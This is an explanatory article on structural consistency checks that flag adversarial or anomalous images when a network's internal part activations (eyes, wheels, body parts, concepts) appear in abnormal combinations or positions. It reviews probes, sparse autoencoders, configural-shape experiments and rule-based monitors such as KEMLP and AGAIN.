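# Detecting adversarial and anomalous inputs from broken part configurations inside neural networks

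## What is a part configuration inside a network, and when is it broken?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a label, such as "face" or "car". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from examples. A deliberate change to a picture can make them output the wrong label even when a person would notice nothing odd. Some defences examine the signals that the network computes between the pixels and the label. In a trained network, some of these signals rise where an eye, a wheel or a limb appears. In ordinary pictures they occur in regular combinations and places, with eyes in pairs above a nose and wheels under a car. A structural consistency check is a detector that flags an input when its internal signals depart from these patterns. It can detect attacks as well as unintended anomalies, such as a wrongly assembled product or a scene unlike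 anything in the training data.

### From pixels to feature maps

The classic image network is convolutional. Its basic component is a filter, a small grid of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. It then sets negative sums to zero. The resulting grid is called a feature map, and each number in it is an activation, which is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to all of the previous layer's maps together. An early filter might respond to a single edge, while a deeper one can respond to a combination of curves and textures.

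Feature maps get smaller in later layers. In VGG-16, the network with 13 convolutional layers studied in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the first layers work at the full 224 × 224 pixels, while the last produce 512 maps of 14 × 14 cells, so each cell stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The region of the image that influences a cell, its receptive field, is larger still. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) note in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* that the receptive field in high layers is generally larger than the part, especially a small one such as an ear, and that a filter may respond to a part that is off-centre in the field. Any position that a check reads from a late feature map is therefore approximate.

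Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into square tiles and compute a list of numbers for each tile. Successive layers update each list using information from the other tiles. Both designs provide much the same data for a structural check, a coarse grid of locations with a vector of activations at each.

### Reading a part from the activations

A part activation is an internal signal that is high where a given object part appears. A concept activation is the same kind of signal for any feature a person could name, such as stripes or snow. Nobody labels these signals during training, so researchers have to work out afterwards which part or concept each one corresponds to.

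The simplest candidate is a single neuron, meaning here one filter and its map. Bau and colleagues kept the top 1% of each filter's activations and compared the regions where they fell with the regions that a separate segmentation network labeled as head, tree, wheel and so on. They scored each match by dividing the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered, then named each filter after its best match among 1,825 concepts. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which was trained only to classify scenes, contained filters for 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. The overlaps are loose, with one filter named "airplane" scoring only 9%, yet a simple threshold on that filter's peak activation separated airplane photographs from others with 85.6% balanced accuracy. A neuron can evidently detect an object fairly well even when its map matches the object's outline poorly.

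The larger problem is coverage, because a check can test only the parts for which the network has a readable signal. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues looked for 105 annotated parts in the filters of AlexNet, an older network. Only 34 emerged, mostly large or distinctive ones such as torso, head and wheel, even though the method included fitting each response to the part's bounding box and searching for the best combination of filters.

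Combining filters is the idea behind the linear probe. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found that most concepts need several filters to encode them and that one filter often helps to encode several concepts. A probe accordingly takes a weighted sum of all the activations **a**(u) at a location u and squashes the result to a value between 0 and 1:

p(u) = σ(**w** · **a**(u) + b)

Researchers fit the weights **w** and the offset b to images in which people have marked the part, and leave the network unchanged. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, attached such probes for body parts to existing object detectors and obtained maps of how likely each location is to show a given part, such as an arm. A probe doesn't have to use every filter. The sparse version of Net2Vec that *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept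 Distributions* (2023) uses for comparison keeps 16. Probes need labelled examples of every part, so they can't find parts that nobody has labelled.

A sparse autoencoder dispenses with the labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector **x** as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds **x** from that list. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied to vision transformers, the two steps are

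f(**x**) = ReLU(W_enc(**x** − **b**_dec) + **b**_enc) and **x̂** = W_dec f(**x**) + **b**_dec,

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² plus a penalty on the size of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each vector with few of them. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features, 32 times the length of the original vector, and computed them separately for each tile, so that a person can see where in the image a feature is active. One feature tracked blue feathers. When they suppressed it in a picture of a blue jay, the classifier's answer moved to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. The feature thus influenced the label and did not merely accompany it.

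Sparse features have faults that can mislead a check for broken part configurations. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several features ("striped belly" into stripes and belly). In feature absorption, a general feature fails to respond to some cases, which specialised features cover instead. A check that reads "wheel" from one feature could therefore report a missing wheel when a different feature has responded to it. Klotz and colleagues instead match each concept to a small group of features and count it as present if any of them is active. Their larger autoencoders gave better statistical matches but tended to respond less reliably when a single attribute of the image changed. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features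 in Vision* (2025) also reports features that are not spatially localised, which makes it harder to check where a part is.

Researchers disagree about how much single neurons need to be replaced with other units of analysis. Anthropic (2023) motivated sparse autoencoders with a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron in a language model rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata proposed, as a working hypothesis, that most mixtures like the one in Inception v1 come from ordinary, fixable learning failures. After improvements to that network's architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in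 the original. There is therefore still reason to use probes or sparse features when defending an older classifier.

### What counts as broken

A part configuration is the set of parts active together and their positions relative to one another. Its regularities are of two kinds: co-occurrence structure, which is which parts appear together regardless of position, and spatial structure, which is how those parts are arranged. Whether trained networks use spatial structure in their decisions is an empirical question, but an external check can enforce it on any activations that carry positions.

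A configuration can break in three ways. The set of parts can be wrong, as when a wheel appears in a face. The right parts can be in the wrong places. Or the parts can form a normal object that contradicts the network's output. For example, Schwalbe and colleagues use the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. If the probes find an arm but the detector reports no person nearby, either the probes or the detector is wrong.

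A toy model of a face makes the differences concrete. Suppose that in face images the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth are each present with probability 0.99, and a wheel with probability 0.001. Suppose also that each facial part has an expected position relative to the centre of the face, with Gaussian scatter of standard deviation σ around it. The check adds up penalties in nats, units of surprise based on the natural logarithm:

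- a part that is present costs −ln p, and a part that is absent costs −ln(1 − p), where p is its probability of being present;
- a facial part at distance d from its expected position costs d²/2σ².

The position penalty is the negative logarithm of exp(−d²/2σ²), the formula Schwalbe and colleagues use to express how close two points are. If every part in an ordinary face lies half a standard deviation from its expected place, each part's penalty is 0.125 nats.

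| Image | Co-occurrence penalty | Position penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal face | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Mouth four standard deviations away | 0.04 | 8.38 | 8.42 |
| Normal face plus a wheel | 6.95 | 0.50 | 7.45 |

The displaced mouth alone adds 4²/2 = 8 nats to its image's score, and the wheel adds −ln 0.001, or about 6.9 nats, to its own. With an alarm threshold of 3 nats, the full check flags both abnormal images. A check on co-occurrence alone misses the displaced mouth, because that image contains the parts a face should have and scores 0.04, the same as the normal image.

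Neither penalty catches a contradiction with the label if the check always uses the face model. If an attack changes the network's output for the normal face to "car", the image still scores 0.54 under the face model. The check has to score the image under the model for the label the network gave. If cars show a wheel with probability 0.95 and each facial part with probability 0.001, the missing wheel adds 3.0 nats and the four facial parts add 27.6, so the check flags the image.

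The toy example also shows how such checks can wrongly flag benign images. A face in profile hides one eye, which adds a penalty of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, and crosses the threshold. Adding the penalties also treats the parts as independent, but in real faces they shift together when the head turns.

### Bad inputs and the people behind them

Four sources of bad input recur in the literature. An adversarial perturbation is a small change spread over the whole image and computed to make the network err, often too faint for a person to see. An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern, such as a printed sticker, with the same purpose. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker has secretly trained the network to produce a chosen output in response to. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) give the example of a square of white pixels in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy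 of the US standards institute NIST. They point out that the usual backdoor attack requires the attacker to control training data as well as the input image. Distribution shift, which needs no attacker, is a difference between the data a network receives in use and the data it was trained on, such as images from a new camera or country, or an object with its parts in the wrong order.

How hard an attack is to stop depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute which change to the pixels will move the output most. A black-box attacker can only send queries and observe the answers. Vassilev and colleagues place a range of grey-box cases between these two, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Adaptive attacks matter for structural checks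 in particular, because someone who can compute the network's output can usually also compute the check's score and try to lower it.

Two measures describe how well a detector works. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags at a given threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three normal faces score 0.4, 0.5 and 5.0 nats, the last for a face in profile, and two attacked images score 3.5 and 8.4. The attacked image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. At a threshold of 3 nats, the detector catches both attacks and wrongly flags one of the three normal faces.

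A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable when attacks are rare. If one image in 10,000 is an attack and the false positive rate is 1%, the detector raises about a hundred false alarms for every attack.

### The assumption behind the defence

Every structural check used against attackers depends on the assumption that an attack changes the network's output without producing the internal evidence that normally goes with that output. This assumption has some support in how classifiers work. When Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 filters in the last convolutional layer that mattered most for recognising a ski resort, accuracy on that class fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where chance is 50%. The four most important filters detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. If a label normally depends on such evidence, a label given without that evidence is suspicious.

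However, the evidence a network uses may not be the parts a designer would choose. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) observes that many different part configurations can give similar recognition performance. A check based on eyes and mouths is of little use for a network that recognises faces by hairline and skin.

In a second, more troubling experiment, Bau and colleagues perturbed a picture of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, although the picture looked unchanged. Activations fell in the filters for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the filters for beds, heads and sofas at places where the image contained no such things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the filters most important to the true and false classes changed most. The attack produced part of the internal evidence for its false label even though it was not designed to evade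 a check. A structural check can therefore succeed only where that evidence is incomplete or badly arranged, and an adaptive attacker will try to fix those flaws.

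## Do image networks register how parts are arranged?

A network's activations can reveal a broken arrangement of parts only if they change when the arrangement changes. At least one well-studied neuron responds this way, but researchers have disputed for years how much classifiers in general depend on arrangement. This dependence varies a great deal with how the network was trained.

### Windows above, wheels below

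*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the first clear example by tracing how neurons in the vision network Inception v1 combine the neurons of earlier layers. The method works because a filter has a separate weight for each position in the block of cells it covers. One car detector has positive weights for windows at the top of the block and negative weights for windows at the bottom, and the reverse for wheels.

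Suppose the block had only two positions and every weight were +1 or −1. A window above a wheel would then give 1 + 1 = 2. A wheel above a window would give −1 − 1 = −2, which the network sets to zero. If all the weights were +1, both arrangements would give 2, and the neuron would respond whenever both parts were present, regardless of their arrangement.

The car detector shows that a classifier can learn spatial structure from labelled photographs. But it is a single neuron that people found by inspection, and it covers only the area of its own block. Inception v1 also averages its last feature maps over all positions before it computes a label, so it loses any arrangement that no filter has captured by then.

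### Silhouettes with one half reversed

Nicholas Baker and James Elder (2022) tested whether trained networks respond to changes in how an object's parts are arranged. They cut silhouettes of animals along the horizontal midline, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, which kept most of the local outline. People recognised fewer of the altered animals than the originals, while the convolutional networks did about as well on both.

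*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes similar evidence from earlier experiments by Baker and other colleagues. They took silhouettes that networks had classified correctly and either scrambled the parts while keeping many of the local edges, or kept the overall shape and changed the edges. They concluded that the networks used local contour and seemed to have no access to global shape.

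In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out two weaknesses of the flipped-silhouette test. Flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing, and black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. Their own test avoids both problems.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

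Each item in their test is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one arrangement the pieces form, say, a wolf, and in the other an elephant. A diffusion model painted them. Such a model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. Here it estimated the noise twice per step, once for the picture as it stood with the prompt for a wolf, and once for the rearranged picture with the prompt for an elephant. The second estimate then had its pieces put back in their original places, and the two were added:

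ε = ε_wolf(**z**) + Π⁻¹ ε_elephant(Π**z**),

where **z** is the noisy picture and Π is the rearrangement. Removing this combined noise pushes one set of pieces towards both animals at once.

The finished test has 72 pairs of pictures drawn from nine kinds of animal. Its configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a model labels both pictures correctly. Random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that responded only to which pieces were present would give both pictures in a pair the same label, so it could be right on half of all pictures and still score zero.

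Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table compares four of them and gives their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Model | How it was trained | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | on labels, with receptive fields of at most 33 pixels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | on images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
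| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | on images paired with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The two ViT-B/16 transformers have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but one solved 17 pairs and the other 56. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, solved 12. The best models approached the score of people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second.

Several training methods that make networks favour shape over texture had little or no effect on the score. One was adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has altered. Hardening a classifier this way therefore probably won't make it more sensitive to how parts are arranged.

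BagNets can be used to check whether a model could solve the pairs by looking only at the seams, where the rearranged pieces meet. Their small receptive fields can straddle a seam but can't relate distant regions. The three versions scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so fine detail at the seams is not enough to solve the pairs.

To see what the better models do differently, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention, the operation by which a transformer passes information between image tiles. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of tiles. In a middle layer, the score fell sharply when each tile could draw only on neighbours within one or two tiles, but changed little when those neighbours were blocked and only more distant tiles remained. Early and late layers depended much less on distant tiles, and the label-trained ViT-B/16 also relied on them less than DINOv2 did.

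They then compared the vectors a network produces for different pictures at each layer. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, another high scorer trained with text, two pictures made of the same pieces had similar vectors even if they showed different animals. Just past the middle of the network, the vectors for pictures of the same animal began to converge, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference to similarity. In ResNet-50, even at the last layer, the vectors for the wolf and the elephant made of the same pieces were more alike than those for two wolves made of different pieces.

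This evidence concerns whole objects. A piece that serves as an ear in one picture may be part of a leg in the other, so the test never moves a recognisable ear to the wrong place. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly probe how models compose objects from parts. A high score shows that the label depends on arrangement, but not that the network has a separate signal for each part or that one misplaced part would produce an activation pattern abnormal enough to flag.

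### Openings in a fogged mirror

A newer test removes the object's own colours and textures, leaving only its outline and some internal edges to identify it. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) drew fogged mirrors with a clearer opening, shaped like an object such as a guitar, that shows an unrelated scene. They then cut the opening into tiles, rows or columns and shuffled the pieces, which kept its area the same.

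All seven networks in this comparison gave the right object a higher score when the opening was intact than when it was scrambled. For DINOv2, the right label ranked on average 223 places higher among the 1,000 possible labels. The networks still rarely named the object correctly, with accuracy between 0.2% and 6.7% for intact openings and zero for scrambled ones.

The activations contained more information than those answers suggest. When Vadaei and colleagues trained a new classifier on DINOv2's activations for such pictures, it identified 25% of objects behind intact openings and about 1% behind scrambled ones, which is chance level for 100 categories. On 32 objects with mirrors and scenes absent from training, its accuracy with intact openings was 12.5% (confidence interval 3% to 25%).

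Vadaei and colleagues caution that scrambling changes more than arrangement. It preserves the area of the opening exactly but other geometric properties only roughly, and the finished pictures still differed in contrast and brightness gradients. Only 38% of tile scrambles passed the team's matching checks, compared with 67% of row scrambles and 72% of column scrambles. Intact openings kept their advantage when the comparison included only scrambles that passed, but the team doesn't claim that the recovered information is purely geometric. The anagrams control local content better because both pictures contain the same pieces.

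The same models do well on both tests. When Vadaei and colleagues showed the bare shape in black on grey, without a mirror or fog, SigLIP2 named 65% of objects, DINOv2 55%, ResNet-50 32%, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 12%. Large commercial models can do well even in the fog. With ten options to choose from, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 79% of objects and people about 70%. But a customer who can only query such a model has no access to its activations, so they can't build a structural check on them.

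### How reliably can a part be read?

A check can make little use of a network's sensitivity to arrangement if it can't tell where the parts are. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how well concept activations in transformers match the regions that people have marked. They scored each tile for a concept much as a linear probe does. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of tiles inside a marked region scored above the cutoff for the top 2% of tiles from images without the concept, so most looked like background. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the signals for both "animal" and "person" were high at the dog, although no person was there.

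The strongest activations were far more dependable. Most images containing a concept had at least one tile that clearly stood out, and the best way to detect the concept was to use only the highest-scoring tile. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, this method had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging all tiles. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold so high that only 5–10% of the activations inside marked regions exceeded it. Lowering the threshold added more false signals than true ones.

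Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of attention, in which one component both selects tiles by a concept and writes the same concept back into them. If Δ is the difference between two tiles' scores, the next layer has

Δ′ = (1 + λγV)Δ,

where γ and λ measure how strongly the component reads and writes the concept, and V is a variance of the scores, weighted by attention. All three are positive, so differences grow from layer to layer. When a few tiles have much higher scores than the rest, differences among the top tiles grow fastest, and those tiles pull away. After many layers, attention settles on the most extreme tiles and the relative differences between the high-scoring tiles shrink again.

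A structural check can establish that a part is present more easily than it can establish where the part is. The strongest tile may lie anywhere within a part, so its distance from the expected position is a noisy measure of displacement, and weaker activations elsewhere don't reliably trace the part's outline. Detection generally needed a high threshold, but with sparse autoencoder features it worked about equally well across a range of thresholds, probably because their training already suppresses weak signals. The quality of probes for body parts matters most for checks that use written rules.

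Some researchers have recently argued for using single neurons as an alternative to probes. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features.

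A neuron that responds to a single feature may still be a poor part detector. Cammarata now believes that the Inception v1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In 2020, Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, had ruled out a shared feature because images generated to activate the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If the V-shape reading is right, the neuron is easier to explain, but a check that used it to find cat faces would still find them on cars. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons mix unrelated concepts in about 1% of cases or fewer, but their finding concerns what a neuron adds to the output, while a check depends on what makes the neuron fire. For example, one of their neurons promotes the name "John" for both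 a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel.

Neurons have so far been worse detectors than trained methods. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually identified harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one language model, the stronger a neuron's activation, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely a description could predict it. Goldberg and colleagues found something similar for concept vectors.

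Most of this work is on language models, and the broader claims are contested. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) still warn that mixtures of unrelated patterns can undermine explanations based on single neurons in vision networks. Anyone building a check on neurons would have to test each neuron against labelled parts and use only its strong activations.

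### Which networks suit which check

The best candidates for a spatial check are transformers trained either without labels or on images paired with text, such as DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. Their activations depend on how parts are arranged across the whole object, and each tile has a known position. If EVA-CLIP is typical, the check should take its part signals from layers before the final ones, because in the final layers the vector for the whole image no longer reflects which pieces the image contains.

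In ResNet-50, and probably in the label-trained ViT-B/16, the vector for the whole image supports little more than a check of which parts appear together, because rearranging the parts changes the vector too little. ResNet-50's feature maps do retain coarse positions until the network averages them. A designer can therefore add a spatial check that uses the network only to detect and locate parts, then compares their positions with a separately learned layout. Some defences against adversarial patches instead train a model specifically to encode layout. Both approaches work better for large, well-separated parts than for small ones, because activations locate parts only roughly.

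A separate spatial check may find more arrangement errors when the network it protects is insensitive to arrangement. An attack on ResNet-50 could succeed with the right parts in the wrong places, because the label hardly depends on where the parts are. An attack on SigLIP might have to imitate the arrangement too, which would leave fewer errors for the check to find. This is conjecture, because neither the anagram nor the mirror experiments included an attacker.

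## Can written rules about parts expose a wrong prediction?

A written rule can expose a wrong prediction when a network detects the right parts but gives an answer that doesn't fit them. Three systems that check such rules caught many ordinary errors and attacks in tests, but none of the tests included a white-box attacker who tried to satisfy the rules.

### Body parts without a person

Schwalbe and colleagues turned their rule that heads and limbs belong to a person into a monitor for two object detectors, using probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. At each pixel p, the rule is

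F(p) = IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p)

The left side holds if at least one probe finds its part at p. The right side holds if the detector reports a person at or near p, although in most of the experiments the person had to be at p itself. Each pixel inside a detected person's bounding box takes the box's confidence score.

The probes and the detector give scores between 0 and 1, not a yes or a no. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore used fuzzy logic, which allows any truth value in that range and replaces the logical words with arithmetic. In one version, product logic, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab and "if a then b" becomes 1 − a + ab. The alarm value M is one minus the truth of the rule:

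M = 1 − (1 − a + ab) = a(1 − b),

where a is the score for a body part and b the score for a person. The alarm is high only where a body part is likely and a person is not.

Suppose that at some pixel the arm probe gives 0.8, the wrist probe 0.5 and the other probes 0, while the person score is 0.2. Then:

- the body-part score is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9;
- the truth of the rule is 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28;
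- the alarm value is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags the pixel. If the detector had given a person score of 0.9, the alarm value would have been only 0.09.

Fuzzy logic can also combine weak signals into a stronger one. If the arm and wrist probes both gave 0.45, a yes-or-no version with a cutoff of 0.5 would discard both and raise no alarm. Product logic combines them into a body-part score of 0.70 and an alarm value of 0.56. The result also depends on how the logic defines "if". Another standard definition sets the truth of "if a then b" to b/a whenever a is larger than b. A patch of background with a = 0.02 and b = 0.001 would then break the rule almost completely, and Schwalbe and colleagues found that definitions of this type raised many false alarms at such low scores.

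The monitor's task was to find people that two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, had missed in everyday photographs. Its pixel-level AUROC was about 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.84 to 0.85 for EfficientDet. Using fuzzy logic instead of yes-or-no logic raised the AUROC by less than 0.01.

To judge whole images, Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the alarm values over every window of 33 × 33 pixels, about the height of a head, and kept the highest average. The AUROC fell to about 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.69 for EfficientDet. A single false peak is enough to flag an image, which may explain much of the drop. With a strict threshold, at least 95% of the alarms for EfficientDet were right, but the monitor found only about one faulty image in ten.

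The probes were weak, as measured by their overlap with the marked parts (shared area divided by total area). The eye probes scored highest, with 0.42 on Mask R-CNN and 0.30 on EfficientDet. The wrist probe on Mask R-CNN scored 0.12, and the ankle probe on EfficientDet scored 0.06. The maps are also coarse, so an enlarged map of an arm can extend past the edge of the person's box and break the rule there.

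A second rule, that a person should have a body part, is meant to catch cases where the detector reports a person who isn't there. Its AUROC was 0.93 for Mask R-CNN and 0.985 for EfficientDet. But only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's were false, and the best F1 scores were 0.25 and 0.08. Schwalbe and colleagues tested the monitor only on ordinary errors, not on attacks.

### Sensors that vote on a traffic sign

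The body-part probes read the same layers that the detector uses, so one disturbance can corrupt both. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) uses separate models instead. Its system, KEMLP, adds auxiliary models, or sensors, for a sign's colour, shape and content to a traffic-sign classifier. It combines all the outputs into a new label, so it can correct errors as well as reveal conflicts.

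One of two kinds of rule connects each sensor to the label. A permissive rule gives the label when the sensor detects something, so if a sensor reads the word STOP, the sign is a stop sign. A preventative rule gives what a sensor must detect if the label is correct, so if the sign is a stop sign, the shape sensor must detect an octagon.

For a yes-or-no decision about a stop sign, let s₀ be the classifier's answer, sᵢ the output of a permissive sensor and sⱼ the output of a preventative one, each 0 or 1. KEMLP adds up the weights of the satisfied rules for "yes" and for "no". The difference is the logarithm of the odds of a stop sign:

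L = b + w₀(2s₀ − 1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

A permissive sensor adds support for the label when it fires, a preventative sensor subtracts support when it does not fire, and otherwise neither has any effect. Suppose that b is 0, the classifier has a weight of 1, and a permissive STOP sensor and a preventative octagon sensor have weights of 2 each. An attack makes the classifier call a rectangular speed-limit sign a stop sign. Neither sensor fires, so L = 1 − 2 = −1 and the probability of a stop sign is 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. If an attack instead makes the classifier miss a real stop sign and both sensors fire, L = −1 + 2 = 1 and the probability is 0.73. The octagon sensor alone could not have restored the label, because it adds no support when it fires.

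KEMLP learns the weights from examples. Two rates determine how much a sensor deserves. For a permissive sensor, the truth rate α is the share of real stop signs on which it fires, and the false rate ε is the share of other signs on which it fires. For a preventative sensor, α is the share of other signs on which it stays silent, and ε is the share of stop signs on which it does. Gürel and colleagues proved that a sensor's best weight is at least

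ln[α(1 − ε) / ((1 − α)ε)],

with α at its lowest and ε at its highest across normal and attacked inputs. A sensor that performs well only on normal images therefore has a weaker guarantee of influence.

They also proved when the vote beats the classifier. In the simplest case there are n sensors of each kind, all with the same rates, and the two classes are equally common. The classifier is right on every normal input and wrong on every attacked one. KEMLP's accuracy over the whole mixture is then at least

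1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, five sensors of each kind guarantee about 92%, and ten of each kind about 99%, so the sensors can be mediocre if there are enough of them.

The more general condition compares the combined quality of all the models, γ, with a bar that depends on the classifier's average accuracy A over normal and attacked inputs:

γ > √[4 ln(1/(1 − A)) / (n + 1)]

γ is the classifier's accuracy minus ½, plus the truth rates of one kind of sensor, minus the false rates of the other kind, all divided by n + 1. The smaller of the two possible results is used, and it must exceed the threshold on normal and attacked inputs separately. If a classifier is right on 100% of normal images and 5% of attacked ones, and both are equally common, A is 0.525. With the same sensors as before, the condition first holds at n = 15, or 30 sensors, where γ on attacked inputs is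 0.441 and the threshold is 0.431. Fewer sensors may still help, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. As A approaches 1, the threshold rises without limit, which makes sense because a perfect classifier can't be improved.

The proofs assume that the models make errors independently of one another, given the true label and whether the input was attacked. A single perturbation that misleads the classifier and several sensors together violates this assumption. The results also concern average accuracy, so they do not guarantee that every perturbation below a given size will fail.

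Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 12 types of German traffic sign, though in some experiments they replaced the German stop signs with American ones. The table shows the results for a classifier with ordinary training.

| Test | Classifier alone | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Physical attack on stop signs | 5.0% | 87.5% |
| Perturbation of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel | 67.3% | 85.4% |
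| Perturbation of up to 8 levels | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Perturbation of up to 32 levels | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Adversarial fog, stronger setting | 34.2% | 62.8% |

The gain against physical attacks is large, but all the scores in that test are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests that it used only about 40 images. KEMLP also helped adversarially trained classifiers. One of these classified 93.7% of normal images correctly on its own and 96.8% with KEMLP.

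In the white-box tests, the attacker knew the classifier and attacked only that. The sensors therefore faced perturbations designed for a different model, which are much easier to resist than an attack on the sensors themselves. Some black-box tests were harder because the attacker trained a copy of the whole pipeline and attacked the copy, and KEMLP still did better than the classifiers alone. Gürel and colleagues also changed the assumed balance of normal and attacked inputs to suit the kind of test, but a defender wouldn't know this balance in advance. KEMLP kept its advantage when they fixed the balance at one half for 46 attacks.

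### A probability for each combination of concepts

Separate sensors need not be connected to the evidence that the classifier uses. A concept bottleneck model provides that connection by design. Its first stage turns an image into a list of concept scores, such as wing colour or beak shape, and its second stage computes the label from that list alone. A person can read the list as an explanation, and can correct a concept to see how the label changes. But Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReCBM* that the concepts can be wrong or inconsistent. Training also usually requires images in which people have labelled every concept.

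*Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added rules to such a model. Its system, AGAIN, rounds each concept score to present or absent and passes the result, with the predicted label, to a factor graph. The graph is a network of variables and rules, and each rule has a weight between 0 and 1. A rule can require two concepts, or a concept and a label, to appear together, or it can forbid them from doing so.

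AGAIN gives each combination of concepts a probability, given the label:

P(concepts | label) = exp(total weight of satisfied rules) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible combinations. Li and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two concepts, one active and one not, but without weights. Suppose that the concepts are wings and feathers and the predicted label is "bird". Three illustrative rules require wings and feathers to go together (weight 0.8), wings and "bird" to go together (0.9), and feathers and "bird" to go together (0.6).

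| Wings | Feathers | Satisfied weight | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 2.3 | 9.97 | 0.605 |
| present | absent | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.149 |
| absent | absent | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.135 |
| absent | present | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.111 |

An input passes if its probability is more than 0.9 times the highest possible one, which is 0.545 here. Wings without feathers score 0.149, so AGAIN flags the input. It then looks for the concept changes that would most increase the total weight of the satisfied rules, in this case adding feathers, and recomputes the label.

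This threshold is stricter than it looks. Z cancels from both sides of the comparison, so an input passes only if its satisfied weight is within −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, of the best possible total. If some combination satisfies every rule, an input that breaks even one rule with a weight above 0.105 raises an alarm.

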